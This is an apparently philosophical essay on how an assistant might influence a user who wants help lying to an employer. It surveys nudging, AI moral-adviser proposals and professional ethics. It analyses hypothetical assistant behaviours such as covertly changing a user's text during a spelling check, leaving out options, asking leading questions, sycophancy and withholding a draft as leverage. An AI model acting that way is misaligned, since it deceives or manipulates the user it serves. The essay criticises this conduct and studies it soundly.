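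As for character, Bovens compares a nudged person to the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach but still likes juicy fruit. If the user sends the honest draft tonight but goes back to inventing illnesses once nobody arranges the drafts, they have not acquired a lasting preference for honesty. Repeated nudging might make people less able to run their own lives, but it might also build good habits. Bovens treats the balance between these effects as an empirical question that is hard to study. Like Kant's argument about moral perfection, these effects on character matter mainly if the assistant is supposed to improve the user.

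The third objection is about scale and personalisation. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, describes a *hypernudge* as a nudge that software continually updates and personalises using data about the individual and about everyone else. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new one from the car's position and live traffic data. A speed hump, by contrast, slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Yeung worries that the companies behind hypernudges hold far more power than their users, and that one design can affect millions of people at once. She doubts that asking each user for consent is enough to make this legitimate.

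Yeung was writing about search engines and social media feeds. An assistant has the user's account of the situation and can respond to each reaction. If the user ignored the honest draft, the assistant could mention the owner's small staff in its next reply, then rewrite the honest version to sound more like the user. The user could easily reject each move but might never notice the strategy behind them.

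Koralus fears that nudging by AI systems could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". This is hard to reconcile with Koralus's own argument that framing effects are hard to find. For both to be true, either personalisation would have to make nudges much stronger, or weak nudges would have to matter because they reach many people. The second is easy to imagine, since a nudge that changed one message in a hundred would change 10,000 in a million.

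### Nudges as reasons, and boosts

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the premise that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. People often treat a prominent option as a recommendation, for example, and following a recommendation can be rational. Levy discusses a study in which 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient. When the researchers said the scan had already been ordered, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, but Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence.

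On this view, the user may assume the assistant recommends the first draft, which is a reason to send it if the assistant does recommend it and has good judgment. But this reason is weak because the user gets a verdict without an explanation, which again raises the worries about moral testimony. An assistant that has a recommendation can state it and say why in one more sentence.

Levy defends some nudges but not all. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), he concedes only that nudges that appeal to such processes may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. A nudge can also present bad reasons. For example, if the assistant put the honest draft first at random, the user might mistake its position for a recommendation.

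The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudging with *boosting*, which aims to make people better at deciding for themselves. Teaching someone to interpret medical statistics is a boost, whereas choosing the most reassuring way to present the statistics is a nudge. In the job example, the assistant could show the user how to turn someone down by stating the decision and apologising for the short notice, without giving a reason. The user could then do the same next time without an assistant.

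Boosting avoids much of Bovens's worry about character, because the user keeps the skill when the assistant is gone. But it helps only people who want to use the skill. A user who can write an honest refusal but prefers to lie doesn't need a lesson, and might reasonably find one condescending.

### How a reply can steer the user

According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, debate about permissible nudging has settled on three main conditions: the nudge must be easy to resist, transparent, and compatible with people's rationality. The table shows how the first two conditions apply to five things an assistant might do.

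| Means | Example | Can the user see it? | Can the user reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | "Do you think that's fair to the owner?" | Yes | Yes, but one answer is much more comfortable |
| Order of drafts | The honest message comes first | The order, but perhaps not the reason for it | Yes, by copying the second draft |
| Default wording | The user wants "some excuse" and the draft says "for personal reasons" | The words, but perhaps not that the assistant avoided others | Yes, with one edit |
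| Omitted option | The user wants ways out of the job, and the assistant leaves out a message that gives no reason | No | Only if the user thinks of it |
| Quietly softened text | The user wants a spelling check, and the assistant also changes "my mother is seriously ill" to "my family needs me" | Only by comparing versions | Only after noticing the change |

De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that noticing an influence is different from being able to resist it. A user determined to lie will copy the dishonest draft even if they never notice that it was placed second to discourage them. Someone who recognises a leading question may still find it hard to give the unwelcome answer.

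An omission is most powerful when the user doesn't know what is missing. Leaving the illness story off the list would achieve little, because the user thought of it first. Leaving out the message that gives no reason could push the user towards a fuller confession than anyone is entitled to, or back to the lie.

The softened text is the worst of the five. A person who asks for a spelling check has no reason to look for changes of meaning, and the assistant implies that it made none when it returns the text as corrected. The user may then send words they did not choose, and the recipient will hold them to those words. If the owner calls to ask about the user's mother, the user won't know that the message never mentioned her. The new wording is also dishonest, because it still hints at a family emergency.

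The assistant could have got a better result openly, by correcting the spelling and saying it would rather not help with the part about the illness. Good motives do not excuse acting covertly. A user who found out would have to check everything the assistant had ever edited for them.

### Sincere questions and disguised criticism

Koralus recommends that AI systems ask open questions, as in Socratic dialogue, instead of nudging. But a question can also be a criticism that the assistant is unwilling to state. Which one it is depends on how the assistant would respond to the answers. "Is there something that makes you want to avoid telling them you've changed your mind?" is sincere if the assistant would give different help to a user who says the owner frightens them than to one who says the conversation would be awkward. If the assistant asks "Do you think that's fair to the owner?" and would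 keep pushing until the user says "no", the question is a disguised criticism.

A criticism is harder to answer when it is disguised as a question. If the assistant says that the owner may hold the job open, the user can reply that the owner has a second candidate waiting. If the assistant only asks about fairness, the user has to guess what the criticism is before disputing it, and the assistant can deny having made one.

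Even a sincere question may sound like an accusation, because the user can't see how the assistant would use each answer. The assistant can fix this by giving its reason: "I ask because I'd write this differently if you're worried about how they'll react." If it can't honestly add a sentence like that, it should state its concern or drop the question.

### Would the influence survive being announced?

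Thaler and Sunstein borrow a *publicity principle* from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unwilling to defend in public. An assistant can apply a version of this principle in conversation by imagining that it tells the user, at the time, exactly what it is doing and why. The influence passes the test if it would still work and the user would have no good reason to feel tricked.

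The order of drafts passes if the assistant could say, "I put this one first because I think it's better," which turns the nudge into an open recommendation. The default wording passes in the same way. Announcing the criticism behind the leading question would make the question unnecessary, so the assistant should simply have stated the criticism. The omitted option and the softened text fail because both depend on the user not knowing about them. Announcing the omission would give the user the missing option, and announcing the edit would let them undo it.

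Bovens observes that putting fruit first in a cafeteria would be a less effective nudge if a billboard explained why it was there. In a chat, an assistant can announce a nudge in only a few words. It need not explain every trivial choice of order, but it should always disclose when it has changed the meaning of the user's own text.

The publicity principle lets through some influences that it should block. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that satisfying it does not necessarily make a nudge acceptable. Threats can pass because they have to be announced. An assistant that withholds a draft until the user agrees to be honest, for example, must tell the user so. Nudges can also still work when announced. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* cites studies in which nudges worked just as well when people received an explanation of their purpose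 and mechanism. This counts against Bovens's claim that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, but it also means that a user might hear why the honest draft came first and still copy it out of laziness.

Ordinary tact can also fail the test. An assistant might word a concern gently so that the user doesn't become defensive, and disclosing this aim would probably spoil the effect. But gentle wording helps the user consider the reason, and few people would feel tricked if they later found out. In such cases, whether the user would have grounds to object matters more than whether disclosure would weaken the influence.

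An assistant may also not know how it is influencing the user. It could sincerely say that it put the honest draft first for clarity, when it actually did so because its training had made it favour honest drafts. The developer is better placed to apply the test, because it can compare thousands of replies and look for patterns that no single user could see.

The test also covers only how the assistant treats the user. An assistant could tell the user that it had put the most believable illness story first, and the user would probably thank it, but the owner would still be deceived.

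## Proposals for an artificial moral adviser

Some philosophers have proposed AI systems designed solely to make their users morally better. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes software that applies the user's own principles. Klincewicz's *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016) instead proposes a system that argues users out of bad principles. Lara and Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) proposes an assistant that asks questions and leaves the judgment to the user. Volkman and Gabriels's *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) proposes giving each user several advisers that disagree with one another.

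| Design | What goes in | What the machine does | What comes out | Who sets the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giubilini and Savulescu | The user's principles and the facts | Checks how well each option fits the principles | Ranked advice | The user, within limits set by experts |
| Klincewicz | The situation and standard ethical theories | Builds arguments from the theories | A definite answer with reasons | The designers, by choosing the theories |
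| Lara and Deckers | The user's first answer and reasons | Tests the facts, concepts and logic | Questions and information | The user, though designers set the standards of reasoning |
| Volkman and Gabriels | The user's views and the texts of several traditions | Argues from each tradition's point of view | A debate | Each tradition, with the user deciding between them |

All four proposals leave the final decision to the user. Lara and Deckers reject more ambitious proposals in which people simply obey a machine, partly because there is no agreement on which ethical theory to build in. They also think moral progress would stop, since a machine would preserve the values of its time. A machine built in the nineteenth century, for example, might have preserved the view that slavery was acceptable, which many people then held.

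### Applying the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu point out that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may put a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of. Their proposed *artificial moral advisor* would gather the facts and work out which option best fits the user's principles.

One proposed adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives verdicts that hold for everyone, whereas the artificial adviser tells users only what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. Since few people can state their principles precisely, the adviser could ask about particular cases and infer rules from the answers. Users could also pick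 a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

An earlier proposal by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, which Klincewicz quotes at length, includes a method for scoring options. The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. The system then rates each option on how far it upholds or compromises that value, from 1 (upholds) to −1 (compromises), and adjusts the rating by the weight. The simplest way is to multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results for each option.

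Savulescu and Maslen's sample list of values includes keeping promises but not honesty. They say the list is incomplete, so suppose the user who wants to blame a family illness adds honesty and their own comfort to it. The numbers below are invented, with weights in brackets.

| Option | Keeping commitments (0.3) | Honesty (0.8) | Own comfort (0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw with the illness story | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
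| Withdraw honestly tonight | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Start on Monday | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

The adviser would tell the user that, given how much they value honesty, they ought to withdraw tonight without the illness story. It could add that starting the job is the next best fit with their values and the lie is the worst. The user can accept or ignore this advice, and the conversation ends.

### Users with bad principles

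If the user sets honesty to 0, the illness story scores 0.3 and the other two options score −0.3, so the advisor now recommends the lie.

Giubilini and Savulescu anticipate this objection. They propose that a panel of experts build in "moral filters" so that the advisor would not, for example, advise people about killing or stealing. These filters help little with legal but ethically questionable requests, because filters loose enough to allow for a wide range of moral views would probably let through a request for help with a lawful lie to an employer.

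They also reply that surprising advice can make people rethink their principles. A committed utilitarian who is told to give most of their income to charity might decide to give a third, or might abandon utilitarianism. The goal of this process is *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles fit their judgments about particular cases. But this works only if the advice surprises the user, so it won't help when someone wants permission to lie and gets it.

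Klincewicz gives the harder case of John, a white American with a racist upbringing, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does nothing. An adviser could tell John that reporting the officer would fit the values he claims to hold, justice and benevolence. John would reply that he cares about both, but that Chinese people don't count. Klincewicz therefore wants a system that gives John arguments from Kantian ethics, utilitarianism or another established theory. John may still ignore them, but he would at least have to face the conflict between those theories and his racism. In the job example, such a system might give the argument that the user's plan works only if the owner doesn't know about it, so the owner could never agree to it.

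In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) objects that Klincewicz assumes people can easily tell moral from immoral behaviour, whereas they usually turn to ethics because the answer isn't clear. The objection is good in contested cases, but not in John's.

Klincewicz's plan for making the arguments effective is more troubling. He suggests exploiting the trust people place in automated systems, which he admits is sometimes undeserved. Yet he argues that his system is not paternalistic because it persuades people with reasons and lets them decide. A user who gives in because software seems reliable is not responding to the reasons. People may not have this trust, either. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed humans had written, whatever the real source. Richter, however, cites research in which people found AI more trustworthy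 than human ethics experts.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers object that users of the artificial moral adviser would learn very little, because they enter their values and receive an answer without needing to understand how the two are connected. If the machine broke down, they might decide no better than they did before using it. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference rather than deeper reflection. The worry about moral testimony therefore still applies, even though the principles are the user's own.

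In Lara and Deckers's design, the user first proposes an answer. The assistant then checks factual claims, asks what unclear words mean, points out faulty logic and tells the user about relevant debates in ethics. It also warns users when they are too tired or hungry to think well. The user makes the final decision, and the assistant advises them on how to carry it out.

Suppose the user says the illness story is fine because it hurts nobody. The assistant asks what makes them think so, and the user answers that the owner will just call the next candidate. The assistant asks whether the owner might wait for the relative to recover. The user hadn't thought of that and now argues instead that a white lie is kinder than admitting they no longer want the job. The assistant asks what they mean by a white lie, and whether they would accept one from an employer who was withdrawing an offer.

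The first design gives the owner's interests only as much weight as the user assigns them. The Socratic assistant makes the user think about what the owner might do, but it gives no recommendation, and the user may still choose to lie. Lara and Deckers propose no moral filters, and their assistant helps carry out whatever the user decides, so it would apparently help with a lie that the artificial moral advisor had ranked last.

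### Whether the questions are neutral

Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values, but their sample questions show how difficult this is. The question "Do you know that this is not a common value?" puts pressure only on people with unusual views. When a user's principles conflict, Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to ask for a higher principle that reconciles them, although some philosophers deny that there is one. Someone also has to choose which assumptions the assistant should question, such as whether to ask why the owner deserves a lie or why the owner deserves the truth.

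Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, replies that the assistant is neutral about *substantive* values, which concern what is right, but committed to *procedural* ones, which concern how to reason. Lara thinks consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy are enough to rule out many moral positions, and users can choose among the rest. This is a good defence of asking whether the owner might wait, since that is a question of fact. It is a weaker defence of a feature Lara adds, which helps users imagine how other people think and feel. Lara justifies this feature by saying that morality requires equal consideration of everyone's interests, but people who believe they owe more to their family than to strangers might disagree.

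Volkman and Gabriels don't think an adviser should be neutral. The real Socrates had his own views and was "not a neutral librarian". They also raise a dilemma for any adviser that leaves decisions to the user. If it applies only the user's values, it can't improve them much. If it promotes particular values, people who don't already share them must either obey it or carry on as before.

Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that debate with the user and each other. A virtual Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher, might say that the user can't control how the owner reacts but can control whether they lie. A virtual Confucius might ask what a person owes after making a promise. Each mentor is openly partisan, and the others challenge it, much as rival scientists expose each other's biases. Volkman and Gabriels accept that this could make moral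 improvement harder and leave people without an answer. A user could also keep asking until one mentor approved of the lie.

### Moral deskilling

*Moral deskilling* is the loss of moral skill through lack of use. Lara and Deckers take the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and Volkman and Gabriels use a similar argument:

1. Good moral judgment is a skill.
2. Skills weaken without practice.
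3. People who leave their moral decisions to a machine get less practice.
4. So their moral judgment will weaken.

Volkman and Gabriels add that people need this skill to notice the machine's errors, so if the skill decays, nobody can correct them.

People have had similar fears about older technologies. *Engaging with Film to Teach Students About Virtuous Outsourcing of Cognitive Tasks* cites Socrates' warning, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would make people forgetful. Writing may well have weakened memory, but most people consider it a good trade because they can look things up. The trade is worse for moral judgment, because a person who can no longer judge well has no easy way to check the adviser.

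The argument that relying on an adviser weakens moral skills applies most clearly to advisers that give verdicts, since arguing with a Socratic assistant or a group of mentors is itself practice. An ordinary assistant that drafts messages without comment could also cause deskilling, because a user who never writes an awkward message may never learn to turn someone down honestly. Lara and Deckers, and Volkman and Gabriels, infer the loss of moral skills from how skills generally work and don't measure it, so it is plausible but unproven.

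### Responses to language models

Most of these designs imagined specialised software. Richter points out that people now often ask general chatbots for moral guidance, although developers didn't design them for that. A chatbot may lean towards one ethical theory without saying so. It may also be sycophantic, whereas people develop critical judgment partly by being challenged by good friends and teachers. Sycophancy is a particular problem for a Socratic assistant, which needs to keep asking questions even when the user sounds annoyed.

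In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Mensch and Ochasi (2025) worry about *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards, such as shifting responsibility onto someone else. A user might feel less guilty about the illness story because an assistant wrote it or an adviser approved it.

Language models could also learn a user's values without asking. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model trained on a person's own writing, which would infer their values and update as those values changed. It would also help them reflect on who they want to be. This reflection is essential because behaviour is poor evidence of ideals. If the user has often made false excuses, the model might conclude that they don't value honesty, when they do and are ashamed of lying.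 It would then approve of the kind of failure that the original adviser was meant to prevent.

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave language models different personas and discussed six moral scenarios with them. A persona modelled on a virtuous person did best overall. A Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection in existential dilemmas, and a "Guardian Angel" persona did best at giving emotional support in bioethical crises. The overall result fits the argument in *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) that advice improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally rather than merely telling them what to do.

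*Staying with the Uncertainty* (2026) compares persuasive and sycophantic advisers with ones that keep a moral question open. A second language model plays the user, so the comparison can't show whether a person in a hurry would put up with the advisers' questions.

### Users who did not ask for moral help

These designs are hard to apply to everyday assistants mainly because they assume a user who wants moral help. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a tool that people can choose whether to use. Klincewicz argues that anyone who uses his system has at least tacitly consented to its advice. Lara concedes that only people who already see some value in examining their lives will be willing to take part. The Sunday-night user has asked for a message to an employer and has not agreed to receive moral advice.

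Each design loses something it needs if the user doesn't cooperate. Without weights from the user, the artificial moral advisor must guess the user's values or interrupt with a questionnaire. The Socratic assistant has no moral claim from the user to examine. A debate between Epictetus and Confucius would be absurd if the user hadn't agreed to it. Klincewicz's system could still offer an argument, and he could still say that it persuades without coercing, but he could no longer appeal to the user's consent.

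A developer could offer any of these advisers as a separate mode that people turn on. That would respect their choice, but the mode would mostly reach people who already worry about their conduct. It probably wouldn't reach someone who sees nothing wrong with the illness story.

Small parts of the designs would still work in an ordinary reply. Like the artificial moral adviser, an ordinary assistant could give conditional advice without assuming what the user values, in a single sentence such as "If you'd rather not lie to them, you can leave out the reason." It could also ask one question, as the Socratic assistant would, if the answer would change the draft.

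## What lawyers, doctors and therapists may say about a client's morals

Lawyers, doctors and therapists often help people whose lawful plans may hurt someone else, and their professions have written rules on what they may say to such clients. The rules reflect long experience with clients, though professions also write rules to protect their members' income and reputation. The user who wants to blame a family illness for not starting work on Monday would get a different response from each of the three.

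### What the rules let lawyers say

Nearly every American state bases its rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to give candid advice and permits them to raise "moral, economic, social and political factors" that bear on the client's situation (reprinted in ACC, 2024). Because the rule uses the word "may", lawyers can choose whether to raise these factors and face no discipline either way (introduction to the rules, in American Inns of Court, *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*).

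According to the comments on Rule 2.1, a lawyer is not "a moral advisor as such", but purely technical advice can be inadequate, especially when a plan's effects on other people are the main issue. If a client with legal experience asks for technical advice only, the lawyer may take the request at face value. If the client is inexperienced, the lawyer may have to point out that the matter involves more than the law. Lawyers generally wait for the client to ask, and they ordinarily have no duty to give advice the client has said is unwanted. They may still volunteer advice when that seems to be in the client's interest.

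According to a comment in the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American law, advice on nonlegal matters may be especially fitting when a client seems to have overlooked them or underestimated their importance (cited in Ratnaswamy, 2018, *The Lawyer as Advisor on “Other Considerations”*). By that standard, a lawyer has little reason to tell the Sunday-night user that lying is wrong, but a good reason to mention that the owner may hold the job open.

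Clients decide what they want to achieve, and lawyers consult them about the means. When they disagree about means, according to the comments on Rule 1.2, lawyers usually defer to the client on expense and on "concern for third persons who might be adversely affected". The original comment, quoted in the legal commentary *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, was firmer and said that lawyers "should defer" on both. Massachusetts keeps the newer wording in its *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* but also tells lawyers to reject requests for abusive tactics. Within the law, then, the profession mostly lets clients decide how much an outsider's interests should count.

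Lawyers have more control over their own part in a plan. They must not help with conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent. With the client's informed consent, they can also agree to do only part of a job, leaving out steps they find "repugnant or imprudent". If a client insists on something the lawyer considers repugnant, the lawyer may withdraw under Rule 1.16 (American Bar Association, *Client-Lawyer Relationship*), but must then take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice and handing over papers. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) describes such fundamental disagreements as comparatively rare.

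The rules also require lawyers to tell clients if they will not do something the clients expect. A comment on Rule 1.4 forbids lawyers to withhold information from a client to serve "the interests or convenience of another person". So a lawyer could not protect the owner by leaving a lawful option off the list.

If the Sunday-night user asked a lawyer to write to the firm, the lawyer would probably start by explaining that the user can leave without giving a reason. The lawyer might add a sentence about the owner, and would then accept the user's decision to withdraw. Although lawyers are unusually tolerant of their clients' aims, the lawyer would not put the made-up illness in a letter under their own name, because Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to third parties.

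### Whether a lawyer should screen clients' plans

On the traditional view, a lawyer pursues the client's lawful aims with zeal and is not morally responsible for them. Stephen Pepper's *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) is the best-known defence of this view. One of Pepper's examples is a parent who wants a will that disinherits her children for opposing the Vietnam War.

1. The law is meant to give people more control over their own lives.
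2. Giving people that control is morally good.
3. In a society with so many laws, people often need a lawyer to use them.
4. So a lawyer who turns away lawful but objectionable plans denies some people a good that the law offers to everyone.

Pepper also argues from equality that what the law allows a person to do shouldn't depend on which lawyer they happen to consult. In *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban* (1986), he imagines a client who wants to know the law on euthanasia. One lawyer would explain it and another would refuse, which he calls "hit-or-miss moral screening". He also quotes the law professor Albert Alschuler's warning that if lawyers became as loyal to opponents and the public as to their clients, the clients "would only have judges". *The Role of Attorney Conscience* adds the practical advantage that lawyers can concentrate on their craft without having to study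 moral philosophy.

The philosopher David Luban replied in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). He accepts that it is good for people to make their own choices, but denies that this makes it good to help with whatever they choose. He adds that people abandon many bad schemes because others would refuse to cooperate. Often they foresee the refusal and drop the idea almost at once, without noticing that anyone stopped them. A lawyer's refusal is one more obstacle of this kind. The title refers to Aristophanes' play *Lysistrata*, in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war.

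Luban cites an anecdote in which Abraham Lincoln told a prospective client that he could probably win him $600 from a widow with six children. Lincoln added that "some things legally right are not morally right", turned down the case, and advised the man to make the money some other way. He stated his objection briefly and left the man free to hire another lawyer.

Luban's point about obstacles applies to AI assistants. A user might be too embarrassed to ask a friend to write the illness excuse. An assistant that writes it without comment removes that obstacle for everyone who uses it.

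The two disagree less about talking to the client. Pepper worries that lawyers are trained to see law as a set of costs and predictions, so that "stay within the law" no longer limits clients much. A client might ask how likely inspectors are to notice some pollution, just as the user might ask whether employers check excuses. Pepper's most promising remedy is a "moral dialogue" between lawyer and client, which he says adds a second moral voice to the decision. Rodes (2002), in *Forming an Agenda*, also wants lawyers to form their consciences in dialogue with clients, but is much more willing to let them withdraw afterwards. He thinks no client has a right to anyone's help in committing an injustice.

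Thomas Shaffer and Robert Cochran's *Lawyers, Clients, and Moral Responsibility* (1994) describes four ways of combining advice and control. The last column applies them to the Sunday-night user.

| Lawyer as | Who decides | Aim | What the lawyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfather | The lawyer | The client's victory | Chooses whatever gets the user out most cheaply, and ignores the owner |
| Hired gun | The client | The client's autonomy | Explains the options and follows instructions |
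| Guru | The lawyer | The client's doing right | Tells the user to send an honest message |
| Friend | Both, through conversation | The client's becoming a better person | Raises the owner's position and works out a plan with the user |

Shaffer and Cochran prefer the friend. They object to the guru's control over the client rather than to the moral content of the advice, because a client who obeys has not made a moral decision. Kant's argument about moral perfection and the doubts about moral testimony support the same objection. But the friend aims for more than the client asked for. Someone who hires a lawyer to help them leave a job has not obviously agreed to become a better person, and a lawyer who only wants to spare the owner a pointless wait doesn't need to improve the client's character.

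### How far doctors may go into a patient's values

Ezekiel Emanuel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) is the standard medical counterpart. In the *paternalistic* model, the doctor decides what is best and encourages the patient to accept it. In the *informative* model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. The Emanuels think this model wrongly assumes that patients already have clear and settled values.

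In the *interpretive* model, the doctor helps patients work out what they already care about and which treatment fits it. In the *deliberative* model, the doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth having, and may argue that some are better than others. Suppose a patient with flu wants to attend a family wedding. An interpretive doctor might ask what missing it would mean to them, and how they would feel if an elderly guest caught the flu. A deliberative doctor could say that protecting the guests matters more than attending, explain why, and leave the patient to decide.

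The Emanuels generally favour the deliberative model, but they say the doctor may only persuade, not coerce, and may discuss only values that affect the patient's illness or treatment, or are affected by them. They acknowledge the objections that patients come for treatment rather than moral debate, that doctors disagree with each other about values, and that deliberation may become paternalistic. Keeping the discussion to health matters partly answers the first objection, since a doctor who discusses infection with a patient is still doing a doctor's job.

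That limit would largely keep a doctor from commenting on the Sunday-night user's plan. Lying to an employer is not a health matter, and a doctor who heard about it in passing would normally say nothing. If dread of the conversation kept the user awake, the doctor could talk about the dread. But a doctor would have to refuse to write a note confirming the illness. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to make sure that documents they sign are not false or misleading.

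Medicine makes a near-exception for organ donors. A person who has promised a kidney to a relative may change their mind before the operation and be afraid to tell the family. The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* instructs doctors to tell prospective donors that they may withdraw at any time, and that if they do, the team will say only that they were unsuitable for donation. This helps the donor hide a broken promise, because the family will probably assume there was a medical problem.

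The rule exists because relatives can put a donor under severe pressure, and consent given out of fear means little. The wording is also vague, so the team need not invent a disease. Similarly vague wording would suit a user who is afraid of the owner. "I'm no longer able to take the position" protects them nearly as well as inventing a sick relative would. It is still somewhat misleading, and the donor rule offers much less support to someone who merely wants to avoid an awkward evening.

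### Therapists and the people outside the room

The American Counseling Association's *Code of Ethics* (2014) tells counsellors to be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them on clients, and forbids them to refer a client elsewhere solely because of those values. The rule on referrals followed disputes over counselling students who would not help gay clients with their relationships. It leaves counsellors less free to turn a client away than lawyers, who may withdraw over conduct they find repugnant. One plausible reason is that a refusal may badly hurt a client who has just disclosed something shameful.

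The family therapist William Doherty argues in *Soul Searching* (1995) and *The Ethical Lives of Clients* (2021) that many therapists have taken neutrality too far. When a client considers leaving a marriage or cutting off a parent, these therapists ask what the client needs and what would make them happy. Doherty objects that these questions aren't neutral, because they treat the client's interests as the only ones that count. The spouse and children will be affected by the decision but never attend a session. In one of his cases, a newly separated father was thinking of disappearing from his children's lives, and a therapist who discussed only the father's pain would have helped him overlook his children.

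The rule against imposing values allows what Doherty recommends, because a therapist can raise the children's interests and still leave the decision to the father. Doherty calls this work *ethical consultation* and describes five skills, from least to most intense. A therapist might use them with the Sunday-night user as follows.

1. *Listen* for moral concerns that the client expresses. If the user says "I feel bad about doing this", the therapist picks up the guilt instead of soothing it away.
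2. *Explore* the client's thinking about everyone affected, for example by asking what the owner is likely to do on Monday morning.
3. *Affirm* the client's moral concern, perhaps by saying that it is to their credit that they're worried about leaving a small firm short of staff.
4. *Offer perspective*, such as the observation that people who invent an illness often have to keep adding to the story.
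5. *Challenge* the plan by saying, "I'm concerned about what this does to the owner, who will be making decisions based on something untrue."

A therapist may never need the later steps, because a client who is asked about Monday morning may change the plan without being told to. *Soul Searching* includes one further step, in which the therapist says plainly that they cannot support what the client intends and, if necessary, withdraws. Doherty reserves this for serious cases, and a false excuse to an employer is unlikely to be one. Withdrawing for purely personal reasons would also conflict with the counselling association's rule on referrals.

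Doherty's critics could point out that exploring and affirming are pleasant, and that a client may not notice they are leading towards a challenge. A therapist who had already decided the lie was wrong would be asking questions in bad faith, like an assistant that keeps asking about fairness until the user gives a predetermined answer. The sequence is fair only if the therapist would drop the challenge after learning, for example, that the owner had harassed the client.

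### Motivational interviewing

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed *motivational interviewing* into a widely used method for helping people change, originally problem drinkers. It starts from the observation that most people who need to change are ambivalent about it. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it and may come to believe those arguments. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to put people right the *righting reflex* and train counsellors to resist it.

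Counsellors instead ask open questions and reflect back what they hear, paying particular attention to the client's own arguments for change. They can still give information or advice. They usually ask what the client already knows and whether they would like to hear more, then offer a little and ask what the client makes of it. With the Sunday-night user, a counsellor might begin with "Would it help to hear another way people handle this?" If the user agrees, the counsellor explains that the user can leave without giving a reason, and asks how that sounds.

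In *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993), 42 problem drinkers received a two-session check-up, either immediately or after a wait. Those seen immediately were randomly assigned a confrontational or a client-centred counsellor. The confrontational style produced more resistance, and the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, and therapists may have confronted the clients who were already doing worst, so the study is better evidence that confrontation provokes resistance than that it causes drinking.

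Later research found modest benefits from the method as a whole. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies and found a small average effect (0.28 standard deviations) against weak comparisons such as a waiting list, and no significant advantage over other specific treatments. Most of these studies concerned drinking, smoking, drugs and other health behaviour, so they don't show that the method makes people more honest with their employers.

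Using the method for that purpose also raises an ethical problem. A counsellor who draws out only the arguments for change is steering the client, even though every argument comes from the client. That is easy to defend when someone has come for help with their drinking and both sides know the goal. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral on choices where they should not favour an outcome, such as whether to donate a kidney. The Sunday-night user hasn't agreed to work on becoming more honest, so an assistant that drew out only their doubts would be using the method without the agreement that makes it acceptable.

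Asking permission is easier to defend, provided the user is free to say no. An assistant that has already given the user the draft can ask, "Do you want my view on the illness part?" and leave the choice to them. If it withholds the draft until they answer, they may feel they have to say yes to get help.

### How often professionals speak up

Researchers know much less about what professionals actually do. Ratnaswamy found that few court opinions, ethics opinions or articles discuss moral advice by lawyers in any detail. He suspects this is partly because such advice seldom leads to a lawsuit or complaint, so the lack of discussion doesn't show that lawyers never give it. He himself had encouraged a client to consider staying in involuntary treatment for alcoholism.

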